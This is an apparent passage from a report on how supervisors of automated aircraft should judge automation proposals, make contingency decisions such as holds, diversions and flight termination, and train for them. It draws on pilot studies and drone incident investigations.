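On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, the program suggested passing just north of a line of storms. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get this suggestion took that route. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two chose it, while six stayed further from the storms. All these routes were acceptable. To draw the next leg, the sketching pilots had to zoom in on the point where the route turned back south, where they saw how close the storm was and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots saw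 the finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

The researchers had made the same mistake. They had predicted that automatic suggestions might stop pilots from thinking about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that this case would show it.

Doing the work by hand wasn't always better. In another case, the best route went north of a storm, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get the program's suggestion went that way. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, on routes that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had never looked at the wind map. Distrusting software as a general policy would have made these pilots' decisions worse.

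### Why checking did not always help

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one way around the weather in detail, compared with five with the sketching version and three with the request version. A failure to look at alternatives therefore does not seem to explain why pilots accepted the bad route to San Antonio.

Several of the pilots created the better western route but rejected it when they saw that it had moderate turbulence towards the end. They then went back to the program's eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

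Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow explanation. These pilots did check, but they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion. Telling them to be more sceptical might not have helped, because they would probably have said they already were. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen on each route if the forecast was wrong.

The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had not received a suggestion that could have misled him. He chose one point at a time, each time picking the leg that looked further from the storms, and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another sketching pilot flew all the way around the weather to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route required.

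These findings carry over to supervisors better than most pilot research because the task involved no manual flying. The pilots sat at a computer and decided whether to accept a proposed route, much as a supervisor would when the automation proposes a diversion. Their performance had no apparent relationship with how much or what kind of flying they had done, so hiring former pilots may not solve the problem. However, the pilots handled one flight at a time and had roughly 90 minutes for four cases, while a supervisor with three aircraft may have two minutes and no way to draw a different route.

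*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, whose work is closer to a supervisor's because they plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith (1997) reported on the dispatchers and pilots together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, and concluded that a recommendation shown early could affect how people understood the situation as well as how they compared the alternatives. A poor recommendation could strongly influence them towards a poor decision. Designers often keep a person involved as a safeguard against bad software, but that safeguard is weaker if the software has already shaped the person's view of the problem.

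This is another reason for supervisors to form an expectation before they look at the automation's proposal, at least when there is time. Layton and colleagues suggested that the software could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that people have to compare them. They also warned that people might consider only the routes it shows and miss a better one.

How often people reject the software's advice is weak evidence of their judgement. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines, dispatchers accepted 32% of a route-planning program's suggestions, according to Aerospace America. The dispatchers may have been discerning, the suggestions may have been poor, or people may have been too busy to look at them. Finding out would require knowing which suggestions were good.

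Sometimes there is no clear answer. In the last of Layton and colleagues' cases, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans had to avoid an isolated storm that was moving slowly north-east. Going north saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, while going south gave more protection if the storm moved unexpectedly. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Pilots who agreed about the weather could still have chosen different routes if they valued the fuel and the extra safety differently.

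### How likely must a problem be?

A simple rule can combine those values. Let *p* be the probability that a flight needs an intervention, given what the supervisor knows. Let C be the loss from a needless intervention, such as delay, energy use and the risk of using an unfamiliar landing site. Let L be the loss that a needed intervention avoids, minus the loss that intervening causes.

If the supervisor intervenes, there is a probability *p* of saving L and a probability 1 − *p* of wasting C. Intervening is worthwhile on average when the expected saving is greater than the expected waste:

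*p*L > (1 − *p*)C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > C/(C + L)

If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so a supervisor should intervene even when the automation is 98% likely to be right. Interventions may still be infrequent, because genuine problems are rare and even a 1% threshold can be hard to reach.

In this hypothetical example, one flight in 10,000 needs an intervention, and the supervisor detects 90% of these. The supervisor also wrongly suspects a problem on a small share of the other flights. The table shows the results over a million flights if the supervisor intervenes on every suspicion.

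| | False alarms on 1% of flights | False alarms on 0.5% of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that need an intervention | 100 | 100 |
| Needed interventions made | 90 | 90 |
| Needless interventions | 9,999 | about 5,000 |
| Share of interventions that were needed | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Overall result | Loss of about 1,000C | Gain of about 4,000C |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the supervisor's interventions are worthwhile. At 1%, acting on these suspicions does more harm than good, even though the supervisor still catches 90 of the 100 real problems. In both cases, the supervisor is right about roughly 99% of the flights that are fine, so an employer could easily miss the difference.

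Becoming slightly worse at estimating could be enough to cause this. If the supervisor in the air taxi example intervenes whenever the display's prediction is at least six points above their own, they will intervene when the display is right only if their estimate is at least six points too low. If their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.33 points, that will happen on 0.5% of flights. If the standard deviation grows to 2.58 points, it will happen on 1%. Increasing the spread of the errors by about a tenth therefore doubles the number of false alarms.

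The supervisor could avoid some false alarms by waiting for a larger gap, but would then miss more real problems. In this example, that might be worthwhile. With false alarms on 0.5% of flights, the interventions break even if the supervisor detects half of the real problems. Because so few flights have a problem, a small change in the false-alarm rate matters more than a large change in the detection rate.

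It is often better to check a suspicion before acting on it. Suppose a phone call to the landing site confirms 90% of real problems and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. Even the supervisor with the higher false-alarm rate is then left with 81 real problems and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 7.5% of the remaining suspicions are real, well above the threshold. This works only if the call draws on an independent source and the aircraft has enough energy to wait for the answer.

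Better automation makes the supervisor's task harder. If an improved system needs help on only one flight in 100,000, a supervisor with the same detection rate and the lower false-alarm rate would be right about only 0.18% of suspected problems. Intervening on every suspicion would again do more harm than good. A developer could reasonably use this as an argument against overrides, but 0.18% is an average over strong and weak suspicions. If staff at a landing site report a van on the pad, the chance that the flight needs help is far above 1%, even if this rarely happens.

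All these numbers are invented, and no developer has published the real ones. The ratio of L to C also varies greatly. It depends on the command, because a short hold costs much less than a landing in a field. It also depends on who is on board. With passengers, a needed intervention might prevent a loss 10,000 times greater than the cost of a needless one. If one flight in 10,000 really needed intervention, intervening in every flight would then roughly break even under the rule. In that case, the designers should build the precaution into the automation instead of leaving it to a supervisor's suspicion.

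### Can supervisors learn this from experience?

Supervisors will not work out these probabilities during a shift. Most of their decisions will rest on a feeling that something is wrong, so it matters whether experience makes that feeling reliable.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people should trust their intuition. Klein had studied experts with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who predicted poorly. They agreed that sound intuition requires an environment regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and enough practice with good feedback to learn those cues. They also agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

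Much of a supervisor's environment is regular. A headwind of a given strength always delays an aircraft by about the same amount, and the display soon shows how much charge the aircraft has used. A supervisor who predicts the charge at landing can check the prediction several times a day. Estimation could therefore become intuitive, as long as the supervisor makes each prediction before seeing the result.

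Learning when to override the automation is much harder. Suppose the supervisor expects the air taxi to land with 12% battery, diverts it to a nearer pad, and sees it land there with 25%. The supervisor will never find out whether it would have reached the original destination with 12% or 18%. The safe landing doesn't show that the diversion was necessary, because the aircraft would have landed safely at the nearer pad either way, but it still feels like confirmation.

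Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands, and so infected them with the disease he had predicted. Because his predictions kept coming true, he became confident in a skill he did not have. A supervisor who overrides the aircraft could develop the same false confidence, because each override removes the evidence that might have shown it was unnecessary.

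Real problems would also be too rare to learn from. A supervisor who handles 20 flights a day for 220 days a year oversees 4,400 flights a year. At the rates in the example, a real problem would occur about once every two and a quarter years, and false alarms about 22 times a year. If someone checked whether the supervisor's suspicions were right, the supervisor would mainly learn that they were wrong.

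After a diversion, the operator can sometimes find out whether it was needed by using the recorded winds and the aircraft's actual energy use to calculate how much charge it would have had at its original destination. This would give the supervisor feedback on about 22 needless overrides a year, and reducing those is what makes intervention worthwhile. The calculation must not rely on the same faulty data or software that caused the disagreement, or it will wrongly show that the automation was right.

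The remaining failures are those that designers did not foresee. They may have little in common, so a supervisor who has seen several might still not recognise the next one. A long career could make a supervisor more confident in judging these failures without making those judgements more accurate.

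## Contingency decisions: choosing a hold, diversion, landing or termination

Once a supervisor decides that an aircraft's plan is no longer good enough, they have to choose a command while the good ones are still available. The choice takes six steps:

1. Work out how much time there is.
2. List the options that are still open.
3. Rank them by the harm they could do and by how easy they are to reverse.
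4. Give the command.
5. Confirm that the aircraft has complied.
6. Watch the effect on the other aircraft.

The supervisor first estimates how much time is available, because that determines how thoroughly they can carry out the other steps. A supervisor with six minutes can phone a landing site to ask about its pads, but one with 40 seconds has to use the information on the screen. This order is based on reasoning about the task, not on experiments with supervisors.

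### How long the supervisor has

An aircraft's usable minutes are the flying time it has left before it starts on its final reserve, with the energy for landing already set aside. Each alternate landing site then has its own deadline:

latest decision time = usable minutes − flight time to the alternate

If the answer is zero, the aircraft has to turn now. If it is negative, the aircraft can get there only by using some of its reserve.

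Suppose a landing site closes without warning while three aircraft are flying to it. Site A is 5 minutes from each of them and has one free pad. Site B is 8 minutes away and has two.

| Aircraft | Usable minutes | Latest decision time for A | Latest decision time for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 9 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 3 | 6 | 1 minute | 2 minutes too late |

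Aircraft 3 can reach only A, which has a single pad, so aircraft 1 and 2 must go to B for all three to land with their reserves intact. Aircraft 2 and 3 have to turn within one minute, while aircraft 1 can wait six minutes.

Site A is the nearest for all three aircraft, but it is the only option for aircraft 3. A supervisor who considers the aircraft one at a time can easily accept A for aircraft 1 without noticing that this leaves aircraft 3 with no site.

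If it takes 20 seconds to choose a site, send the command and see the aircraft turn, the two urgent aircraft need 40 seconds of the one minute available. One failed command would use the remaining 20 seconds, as would starting with aircraft 1. A headwind that lengthened every flight by 10% would cut the margin for aircraft 3 to 30 seconds and for aircraft 2 to 12 seconds. The latest decision time is therefore best understood as the time by which the aircraft must already be turning.

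### What a hold uses up

The supervisor can cancel a hold at any moment but can't recover the energy it used, so holding is less cautious than it looks. If all three aircraft hold for two minutes, every figure in the table falls by two.

| Aircraft | Usable minutes | Latest decision time for A | Latest decision time for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 7 | 2 minutes | 1 minute too late |
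| 3 | 4 | 1 minute too late | 4 minutes too late |

Without using reserve, aircraft 2 can now reach only A, and aircraft 3 can reach neither site. The supervisor could send aircraft 3 to A and aircraft 2 to B, with each using one minute of reserve. Alternatively, the supervisor could send aircraft 2 to A with its reserve intact and aircraft 3 to B, using four minutes of aircraft 3's reserve. The first plan looks better, but the supervisor would not have had to make this choice two minutes earlier.

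A hold makes sense when the supervisor has good reason to expect the obstruction to clear, and the aircraft will still have somewhere else to go if it doesn't. Suppose a broken-down van has closed the original site, which is two minutes away, and the staff expect to move it in four. Aircraft 1 can wait for the van because it has six minutes before it must leave for B. Aircraft 2 also has enough energy to wait four minutes and then land. But after the first minute it can no longer reach B, and aircraft 3 needs the only pad at A, so aircraft 2 would depend entirely on the staff's estimate. The sensible plan is to divert aircraft 2 and 3 at once and hold only aircraft 1.

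None of the airline pilots in Honeywell's study planned to stay in a hold that threatened the fuel they needed to divert, but each had only one aircraft to consider and did not have to allocate landing pads.

### Ranking the options and confirming the result

A supervisor can cancel a diversion while the original site is still within reach, and a landing order until the aircraft commits to the landing, but cannot reverse a termination. When two options carry similar risks, the one that leaves more alternatives is usually better, because the supervisor may have misunderstood the problem. But the supervisor should not accept greater harm to keep a decision reversible. If a battery is smoking, for example, holding nominally keeps every other option open while the fire spreads.

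Use of the final reserve also belongs in this ranking. In an emergency, landing on a prepared pad after using one minute of the reserve may be much safer than landing in a field with the reserve untouched. A supervisor who treats the reserve as an absolute limit could reject the safer option.

After giving a command, the supervisor has to check what the aircraft does. The British Army's Watchkeeper drone shows why a message on the screen may not be enough to confirm it. According to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017), its operators have no stick-and-rudder control. They select waypoints on a map and the drone flies itself to them, so their job is unusually close to a supervisor's.

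In 2014, a Watchkeeper drone was landing in turbulence when its computer wrongly registered that it had touched the runway. The drone pitched forward, as it would to slow down after touchdown, and dived into the ground. FlightGlobal reports that the landing system indicated to the crew that the drone had landed. They learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the tower's radio frequency, then tried to cut the engine, without effect.

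The false message came from the same system that had made the mistake, so it was not an independent check. Someone at the landing site could have provided one. For a diversion, a controller's radar or a separate tracking system might do the same.

The last step is to check the other flights. Once aircraft 1 and 2 are heading for B, that site is full, so any later flight that lists B as its alternate needs a new one.

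### The 2023 Docklands drone show

On 14 July 2023, 500 small drones took off from a wharf at Docklands in Melbourne to perform a light show over the harbour. Within about two and a half minutes, most were in the water or descending towards it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes in unusual detail what the crew knew and did.

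The drones followed programmed routes while the pilot in command supervised them from a laptop and could tell one or all of them to hold, return or land. The crew also had a hand controller for flying a drone manually or switching off its motors, which a supervisor of air taxis would not have.

The drones' wind limit was 8 metres per second, or 15.6 knots. The last reading on the ground, 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that the crew had measured the wind only at ground level and had not tested for gusts at the show's height. The copilot thought conditions were suitable, and the pilot launched despite having a justified doubt.

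The main events took less than three minutes:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, which begins with a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | The laptop shows errors on 45 drones, indicating that they are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm leaves the launch area and heads for the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot commands a hold, but has not selected any drones to receive it |
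| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |

For about half a minute after the first errors, the swarm was still above the launch site. Ordering it to land then might have put many drones back on the wharf. By the time the hold command went through, the drones were over the harbour in winds of up to 18.5 metres per second.

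The hold could not work in that wind. The drones ran their motors at full power and tilted by as much as 53 degrees, but could not maintain both position and height. Most sank into the harbour while the laptop still showed them as holding. By then, the other commands were not much better. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so sending the whole swarm home would probably have caused collisions, and landing would have put them in the water.

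The pilot recalled seven drones that were still trying to perform the show, and the copilot shut down one that was flying away. In all, 427 drones went into the harbour.

The findings point to several different weaknesses, and better training would have fixed only some of them.

| What was missing | What happened | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the wind display | The laptop showed the wind speed at the drones, but neither crew member knew | Competence |
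| A diagnosis | The crew did not connect position errors on dozens of drones with excessive wind | Competence |
| A warning | The wind display gave no alert above the limit | Display |
| A wind check at height | The wind plan allowed a test with one drone, but the checklists did not mention it | Procedure |
| Spare attention | The pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to avoid a boat's mast | Workload |
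| Freedom to cancel | The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, and the client and new chief executive expected a show | Pressure |

The competence problem began with the employer, which gave its pilots no formal training on the new software version that had added the wind display a few months earlier. At least one of the company's other pilots knew about the display. Under the company's regular proficiency checks, the gap could have gone undiscovered for up to two years.

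The pilot said they would probably have stopped the show if they had seen the wind speed. That is plausible, though people easily overestimate how well they would have acted. The ATSB could not determine whether a crew who didn't know the display existed would have responded to an alert, so it did not count the missing alert as a cause of the accident.

The procedures also encouraged the pilot to wait, because they classed position errors as information to monitor and called for intervention only if a drone kept moving further from its planned position. The checklist included a wind reading every five minutes before the show, but only "if the pilot has capacity", so a busy pilot could skip the most important check.

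After the accident, the company introduced test flights to measure the wind at height and set several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue. These decision points are particularly relevant to supervisors, because a planned stop above the wharf would have required the pilot to decide while landing was still a good option.

Some of this transfers poorly to air taxis. A show pilot mostly gives one command to the whole swarm, whereas an air taxi supervisor may have to send three aircraft to different places. The investigators also suggested that the crew may have been more willing to accept the conditions because the risk to themselves was low. Carrying passengers would make a supervisor less willing to accept such conditions, but it would also add to the pressure to finish the trip.

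### When the pilot chose not to hold

At another light show, in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, the pilot decided not to stop. The crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the whole show was misaligned by seven degrees. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one flew towards the audience and seriously injured a child.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilot then watched the remaining drones and their telemetry. Pausing the show would have taken several steps, and the pilot also had to consider the drones' flight paths and how to recover them. The pilot judged that letting the show finish was safest, and the remaining drones landed without further incident.

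Nobody knows what a pause would have done, so the good ending doesn't prove that the decision was right. But the pilot was right to compare the hold with the alternatives instead of assuming that stopping was safe. The number of steps needed to pause the show is a problem for the designers, because it made that option slower when time was short. The FAA later suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations during the show, but it did not say in its summary whether letting the show continue was one of them.

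### An engine cut that nobody needed

A supervisor can also turn a recoverable problem into a crash. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper drone landed too far along the runway at Aberporth in Wales, and its computer failed to register the touchdown. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the automation abandoned the landing, increased power and climbed away. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reports that the pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended landing point, with a school nearby.

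*Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the Ministry of Defence's conclusion that had "no action been taken by the crew", the drone would have completed its automatic go-around and the crew could have commanded another approach. Forces News mistakenly reverses this conclusion, reporting that the drone would have recovered if the crew had taken control.

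Judged by the six steps, the crew had more time than they used. The drone was climbing, and leaving it alone would have kept every option open, including cutting the engine later over safer ground. To make the decision, they needed to recognise a go-around, which takes systems knowledge.

The press accounts do not establish what this crew believed or what their displays showed, so it would be unfair to conclude that they were simply incompetent. The wider Watchkeeper programme also had problems. After inquiries into two crashes in 2017, Janes reported criticism from Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the former head of the Defence Safety Authority. He said that the manufacturer and the ministry had not fully understood how the drone worked or made the most of simulation, and had given its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". That lack of understanding would make it very hard for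 operators to learn to predict what the automation will do.

### When to terminate a flight

Flight termination makes sense if the supervisor cannot regain control in time, continuing the flight will endanger people, and bringing the aircraft down now will do less harm. It requires stronger justification than a precautionary diversion because a needless termination destroys the aircraft.

The deadline for terminating a flight works much like the one for a diversion. Suppose an uncrewed cargo drone is out of control and flying at 20 metres per second towards a town 1,500 metres away. After its motors stop, it may travel another 300 metres before hitting the ground. Recognising the need, sending the command and stopping the motors takes ten seconds, during which the drone covers 200 metres. That leaves 1,000 metres, so the supervisor has 50 seconds to try to regain control. If the drone's reported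 position could be wrong by 200 metres, the supervisor has only 40 seconds.

Missing the deadline for termination is worse than diverting late. In this example, terminating the flight at 70 seconds could drop the drone on the town, so by then it might be better to let it cross and come down on the far side. The supervisor therefore needs to know where the aircraft would fall as well as where it is.

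In one British case, the operator appears to have followed these criteria when terminating a flight. On 11 December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain stopped responding properly and did not stay within its geofence, the programmed boundary of its flying area. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), says that the operator tried and failed to restore accurate navigation. The operator then confirmed that the drone had not strayed over a populated area and terminated the flight. The drone descended vertically and hit the ground without injuring anyone.

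The navigation module was faulty, so the crew needed another way to confirm the drone's position. The bulletin, which relies on a report form the pilot submitted, does not say what they used. The crew made a reasonable decision, but the company did not want to rely on the next crew working it out for themselves. It concluded that it needed clearer termination procedures, briefed before each flight, and better emergency training. It also added a clear alert for faulty position data.

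The termination command may also fail. In July 2019, a pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram drone during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England, and the "kill switch" did not work. Silicon UK's *Drone ‘Entered Gatwick Airspace’ After Losing Control* reports that the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered airspace where flights arriving at Gatwick Airport wait to land. It drifted until its battery ran out, then crashed about 40 metres from a group of houses. Once termination has failed, the supervisor can still decide whom to warn, starting with air traffic control.

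The crew must also know in advance who will give the command. AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) describes a drone operation between a farm and a hospital in which several people shared control. The remote pilot used a computer some miles away, while a safety pilot at the hospital could fly the drone manually or terminate the flight. This arrangement lets someone near the landing site act, but two people watching the same failure may each expect the other to decide.

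### How range safety officers prepare

Space launch operators have decades of experience with termination decisions. Traditionally, in the United States, a range safety officer follows the rocket's path and can send a command to destroy it if it threatens people. In 1986, after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, the range safety officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying but out of control.

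Part 417 of the FAA's launch regulations, which Part 450 has since replaced, set out criteria for ending a flight. The safety crew had to end it if valid data showed that the rocket had crossed a calculated safety limit, or if the rocket kept flying straight up when it should have turned away from the launch site. They also had to end it if the rocket became erratic and they might lose the ability to destroy it while it could still endanger the public. If tracking data disappeared, they could wait only a calculated time for it to return. The calculations had to allow for the safety officer's decision and reaction time, as the ten seconds do in the cargo drone example.

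The same rules required the safety crew to train for the particular launch and to rehearse it in simulations that included failures. The crew also had to have at least two independent sources for the rocket's position, one of them separate from its guidance system. That requirement addresses the problem on Salisbury Plain, where the navigation system failed.

Other people have already weighed the risks and set the limits, so on the day the officer mainly has to recognise that the rocket has met a criterion and act on it. The officer still needs judgement when the data conflict, but nobody has to decide under pressure how much risk to a town is acceptable.

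A supervisor of cargo aircraft could prepare much as a rocket's safety officer does, by setting written limits before the flight. The supervisor's job is harder in some respects, because the officer watches one rocket for a few minutes, while the supervisor may watch three aircraft for a whole shift over changing crowds and traffic. For an air taxi with passengers, written limits are more useful for deciding when to order an immediate landing. With a limit such as "land now if the battery temperature passes this value", the supervisor doesn't have to choose a value while the temperature rises.

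### The case for preset automatic responses

If people can write down the criteria in advance, software can often apply them faster than a supervisor can. There are only eight ways to send three aircraft to two sites, and a computer can check them all at once. It also avoids mistakes such as starting with the wrong aircraft or launching because a client is waiting. A preset response still works after the link has failed, and controllers can learn beforehand what the aircraft will do.

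Launch operators have moved toward automated flight termination. In 2017, SpaceX began relying on an onboard system that can end a flight without a command from the ground. People still write the termination rules, but they do so before the launch.

The rules can fail in conditions they weren't designed for. On 18 January 2018, a drone took off in Brixton, London, and met winds above its limit. It could not hold its position and automatically tried to return home and land. AAIB (2019) found that the position warning and the automatic return together triggered a software error, which commanded the drone to land before it was over its home position. On the way down it lost its link, probably because it had drifted behind a five-storey building, and then hit a tree.

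Docklands also had a preset termination. A drone that left the permitted area would turn back, and if it stayed outside, its motors would stop. The distance between this boundary and the public depended on the drones' speed and an assumed wind at the published limit. The pilot had left roughly 47 to 54 metres to a public jetty. The investigators calculated that wind at twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres, so the automatic response could have worked as programmed and still dropped a drone on a bystander.

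The supervisor has to decide whether the assumptions behind a preset response, such as the wind limit at Docklands, still hold. If they don't, the supervisor can override the response while the link works, or warn people on the ground if the link has failed.

The supervisor may also have to choose between aircraft when no plan protects them all. After the two-minute hold in the earlier example, a sensible default rule might minimise the most reserve any one aircraft uses, which would send aircraft 3 to A and aircraft 2 to B. But if a passenger on aircraft 2 urgently needs the hospital beside A, a supervisor might reasonably give that aircraft the nearer pad and look for open ground for aircraft 3. Designers can decide in advance who may make that exception and how much reserve it may use, but they can't know which passenger will be on board.

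## Keeping the competencies in use and checking them

A supervisor may go years before an emergency requires overriding a preset response. Ordinary shifts won't give them practice at making that decision, so the employer has to provide it and then check whether it worked. Airlines train and check pilots in simulators, where pilots spend much of the time handling the aircraft. A supervisor could spend all their simulator time on the four competencies, but there seems to be no tested programme for this. The exercises below are proposals, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

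### The trouble with rehearsed emergencies

Before they worked on the 747 navigation experiment, Casner and Geven tested how well emergency training prepares crews, together with another airline pilot, Kent Williams. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 active 747 pilots in the test responded correctly when they first faced emergencies in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

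*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the emergencies as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots took longer to respond when the event surprised them.

These pilots knew the procedures but had little practice at recognising when they needed one. A supervisor will never have to recover from a stall manually, but will still have to recognise problems. This skill matters even more for a supervisor, because the automation carries out most of the procedure. A session announced as "lost-link training" would leave out recognition, the hardest part of the job.

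According to the review, startle may explain some of the pilots' difficulty. A supervisor in a quiet control room doesn't feel the aircraft drop and may be startled less, but would still have trouble recognizing the fault. Exercises should therefore hide which fault is coming, vary how it first appears, and include some sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

### Predicting the next action

The exercise for systems knowledge takes a minute or two. The supervisor picks an aircraft that should change state within the next ten minutes. Before opening the display's forecast, the supervisor writes down what the aircraft will do, what will trigger it and when, then writes a second prediction that assumes the link drops now. The supervisor then opens the forecast, waits for the aircraft to act, and compares the first prediction with the forecast and with what the aircraft did.

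If the supervisor's prediction matches the ground software's forecast but the aircraft does something else, the supervisor and the software may both be using the same outdated rule. The supervisor's answer about what the aircraft would do if it lost its link needs a different check, because the link will usually stay up. It can be checked in a simulator running the aircraft's current software.

Supervisors should also say why they expect each action. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program* (Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues) describes a NASA course in which trainees had to explain every step of a procedure. This revealed which trainees knew the steps but did not understand the system behind them.

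There is some evidence that people won't make such predictions unprompted. Lubold and colleagues describe how 22 of their airline pilots checked whether the aircraft would meet the next altitude or speed limit during the descent into Los Angeles. Only four used rules of thumb to work it out, while the others relied on displays or added information from the charts. Casner and colleagues linked wandering thoughts to navigation errors. However, nobody has shown that a year of daily predictions preserves systems knowledge.

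The supervisor has to answer before looking. In the slide-rule experiment, solving the same problems with an app between tests did not preserve the students' skill.

After a software update, every supervisor should do the exercise on the changed rules before their next shift. If the low-battery threshold has dropped from 30% to 20%, one question about an aircraft with 28% charge and no link will show who is still using the old rule.

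### Briefing from memory

A handover between shifts is a natural time to practise airspace awareness, because the incoming supervisor needs a briefing anyway. It can work like this:

1. A colleague takes over watching the aircraft.
2. The supervisor turns away from the screen and gives each aircraft's destination, alternate, wind trend, nearby restrictions and current controller.
3. The supervisor names the change most likely to spoil each plan in the next 15 minutes, and when it would happen.
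4. The colleague compares the briefing with the display and notes the errors.
5. The supervisor looks again and decides which errors could have led to a wrong command.

The third step keeps the exercise from testing only how well the supervisor recalls numbers. Getting an altitude wrong by 100 feet may not matter, but forgetting that the route to the alternate closes at 15:10 could leave an aircraft with nowhere to land. The display is also an imperfect check on the supervisor's answers, since it won't show a van that nobody has reported. Phoning one landing site each shift would test both the supervisor and the display.

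NASA's experiment on interruptions uses almost the same method, but only to measure awareness. Whether regular practice improves awareness is still unknown. Bainbridge's point about rarely used knowledge is the better argument for the exercise.

### Judging flawed recommendations

To help supervisors practise judgement, an instructor takes proposals from recorded flights and puts faults into some, leaving most unchanged. The supervisor first sees only the situation and writes down a rough plan and the expected charge at landing. The supervisor then sees the proposal and accepts it, asks for a specific check or intervenes. The instructor gives the answer immediately after each decision.

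The faults should be ones the software could produce, such as a missing headwind, an outdated list of open pads or a forecast treated as certain. Some of the sound proposals should look strange, or supervisors will learn to reject anything unusual.

Supervisors rarely find out whether an override in live work was necessary. In an exercise, the instructor can let the overridden plan run and show the result. Writing a plan before seeing the system's recommendation also gives the supervisor some protection against being steered by it.

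Choosing how many faults to include is difficult. If one real flight in 10,000 needs help, a realistic batch would contain almost no faults and take years to finish. A batch of 20 with eight faults is practical, but it could teach supervisors to intervene far too often. The instructor should therefore tell them that the proportion is artificial, vary it, sometimes include no faults, and count a needless intervention as an error. Whether this is enough to prevent over-intervention would need testing.

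An operator should never plant a false recommendation in a real flight. It would be dangerous, and supervisors would start to wonder whether a genuine warning was another test.

### Replaying real contingencies

The last exercise uses real events, with the names removed and the outcome hidden. An instructor could stop the Docklands recording at about 18:30:40, when the laptop showed position errors on 45 drones still above the wharf. The supervisor then estimates the time available, lists the options and gives a command.

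A recording can only show what happened after the original crew's command, so a simulator has to carry out the supervisor's choice. The instructor then runs at least one alternative for comparison. A second version might have calm air and a faulty position sensor, so that the same errors on the screen require a different response. Without that variation, supervisors might learn to land whenever they see position errors.

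The collection should include the Watchkeeper event at Aberporth, where the aircraft was already climbing away safely and the best choice was to send no command. It should also include events that other crews handled well, because a collection of accidents alone would be misleading.

Lubold and colleagues recommend focused review for facts that have faded and practice in context for skills. Their returning pilots remembered more as they worked through the seven scenarios, but the study had no comparison group that practised differently, and some of the improvement may have been warming up. The study also excluded system failures, so it provides little evidence about practising for emergencies.

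The exercises need different settings:

| Exercise | During live duty | In a simulator | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Yes, for routine changes of state | For lost links and combined faults | Pilots who followed the flight made fewer navigation errors |
| Brief from memory | Yes, with a colleague watching the aircraft | For storms and closures that affect several aircraft | Researchers use a similar method to measure awareness |
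| Judge recommendations | Only by estimating before looking | For all deliberately flawed proposals | Early suggestions influenced pilots and dispatchers |
| Replay contingencies | No | Yes, because the aircraft must respond | Familiar training did not prepare pilots for unfamiliar versions |

Live exercises should stop when the workload rises, so busy supervisors will practise least. The employer therefore has to record what each person has missed and make time for it elsewhere.

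### NASA's three-day course

Revesz and colleagues describe a course that is one of the few published attempts to train people for a similar job. NASA's Langley Research Center needed ground control station operators who could act as pilot in command of a small drone beyond visual range, without a safety pilot nearby. The five people who took the course already had two lower ground-station qualifications.

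Participants spent two days in a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, where the same type of autopilot and onboard computer used on the real drone flew a simulated one. The third day was for assessed scenarios. The programme also included live flights, but the instructors introduced emergencies only in simulation.

There were nine emergency scenarios, several of them close to a supervisor's work:

- When satellite navigation failed, the trainee had to find the drone's position from radar or a separate tracking signal, then choose between letting it land and cutting its motors.
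- When one data link failed, the trainee had to switch to a backup and order the drone to return after 15 seconds.
- When the drone avoided another aircraft by itself, the trainee had to judge whether the manoeuvre was sufficient. A harder version took place near the edge of the permitted area.
- When both links failed and another aircraft approached, the trainee could only follow the drone on a separate airspace display and tell others where it was.

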